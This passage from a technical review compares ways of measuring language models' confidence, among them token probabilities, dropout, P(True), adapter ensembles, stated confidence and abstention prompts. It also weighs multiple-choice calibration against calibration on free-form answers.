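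The probability of the final answer was nearly useless as a measure of confidence. For Qwen3-8B, its expected calibration error (ECE) equaled one minus the accuracy on both datasets, because the model gave almost every answer a probability near one, whether it was right or wrong. The reasoning has usually settled the final number before the model writes it, so any uncertainty shows up in the probabilities of earlier tokens. The probability of the whole solution was better calibrated in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

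Dropout had a lower ECE than P(True) in 10 of the 15 combinations, and the lowest of all the methods on GSMHard for every model. But it needed a suitable dropout rate for each model and dataset, which Ma and colleagues chose using 100 labeled questions. On those questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower ECE at a rate of 0.10 than at 0.20 for GSM8K (0.159 versus 0.576), but a higher one for GSMHard (0.308 versus 0.141).

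A higher dropout rate makes the passes disagree more, which lowers confidence on every question. Lower confidence suits GSMHard, where many answers are wrong, better than GSM8K, where most are right. Choosing the rate is therefore partly like fitting a temperature, and some of dropout's advantage may come from labeled questions that P(True) did not use.

The same study somewhat supports this explanation. Ma and colleagues also corrected P(True) with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy. On GSMHard, the corrected P(True) had a lower ECE than dropout for four of the five models. The correction had its own advantage because it used as many as 919 labeled questions, although about 50 were enough for a large improvement in a separate test with final-answer probabilities. Like a dropout rate, the fitted curve may not suit other data. A curve fitted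 on GSMHard raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's final-answer probabilities on GSM8K by 0.189.

P(True) can also take much less computation. The usual procedure processes the question and solution again in a new prompt. Appending the true-or-false question to the existing solution instead cut the extra tokens by 88% on average, and the ECE was as good or better in 10 of the 15 combinations.

Low-rank adapters are another way to get several predictions from a large model. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. An adapter ensemble trains several pairs of B and A from different random starts and averages their predictions. A Bayesian adapter fits a probability distribution over the entries of B and A, then draws several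 versions from it. Unlike dropout, both methods require training, but they avoid storing several complete models. Disagreement among the predictions is easiest to measure over a short list of options, for the same reasons as with older ensembles.

### Stated confidence on free-form answers

Many commercial models return text but no token probabilities, so users can only ask for a number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this on free-form TriviaQA questions with DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Asking in a second request for the probability that the answer was true gave 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude. Measuring the answer's agreement with three further samples gave lower AUROCs, 0.765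 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated some of their errors every time.

The test had only 99 questions, and the models got nine and eight of them wrong, so these differences are very uncertain. The effect of wording is still a reason for caution, because asking for the probability of being wrong instead of right, or rephrasing the request in another equivalent way, moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

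Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combine stated confidence with a decision about whether to answer. They examined stated confidence in both free-response and multiple-choice questions, but their main experiments use short free-form answers to factual questions. The prompt asks for a confidence, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announces a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". A model that maximized its expected score would answer when

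p − (1 − p) ≥ 0.4, or p ≥ 0.7.

This is Chow's rule with different payoffs. A model that abstains gets a second request for its best guess, which shows whether it would have been wrong.

On PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini originally answered 97% of the questions, and 53.3% of those answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56.4%, and 35.5% of those were wrong. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same share from the top did slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. For Llama 3 8B, the new prompt did better than ranking, with 51.5% of the answers wrong compared with 57.1%.

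The models did not follow Chow's rule closely. Using a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. The confidence threshold for answering should then have risen to 0.994, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. An operator who has a specific penalty for errors in mind therefore has more control by applying a threshold to the model's confidence than by describing the penalty to the model.

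### The same questions with and without options

Multiple choice still has advantages for testing confidence. The probabilities cover every permitted answer, so a researcher can compute entropy or mutual information exactly, and grading only requires comparing letters. Grading free-form answers can distort the results of even simple tests. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that exact matching had marked wrong, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude. Before this correction, some confident right answers counted as evidence of overconfidence. Numerical answers may also be misgraded. Ma and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1-8B lost accuracy because it had learned to mark its final answers in a format their program didn't detect.

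The disadvantage is that the options change what the confidence refers to. If a model can rule out two of four options and assigns equal probability to the other two, a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated. Without the list, the same model might produce the right answer only 5% of the time, so a confidence of 0.5 would be ten times too high. The "none of the above" results suggest the same problem, since models that compared listed answers well were poor at recognizing that the right one was missing.

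Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also ran their ownership test on MMLU without the options, showing the models a single answer and asking how likely it was to be correct. Attributing the answer to the model instead of the user raised the ECE in both formats, but by less without the options (by 0.063 instead of 0.098 for P(True), and by 0.181 instead of 0.261 for the verbal scale). The bias therefore does not come only from the multiple-choice format. For the open format, they report only the difference in ECE between the two attributions, not the ECE itself, so it is unclear whether models that are well calibrated with options stay well calibrated without them.

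Multiple-choice calibration is better evidence of a model's ability to compare given answers than of its confidence in answers it writes, at least until a study measures both kinds of calibration on the same questions. A developer who plans to use P(True) or stated confidence on free-form answers can use multiple choice to rule out a method that fails even there, but needs graded free-form answers to set a confidence threshold.
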